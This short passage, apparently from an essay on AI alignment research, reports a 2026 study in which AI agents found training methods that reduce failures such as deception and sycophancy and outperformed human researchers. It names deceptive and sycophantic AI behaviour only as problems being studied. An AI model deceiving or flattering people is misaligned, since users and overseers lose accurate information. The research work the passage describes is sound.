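AI agents may make other exceptions easier to find. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on larger models, and they beat those of 28 experienced human researchers. But the agents improved their methods by checking them against existing benchmarks. To use such agents against false urgency, a developer would first need a test that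 distinguishes invented deadlines from real ones.
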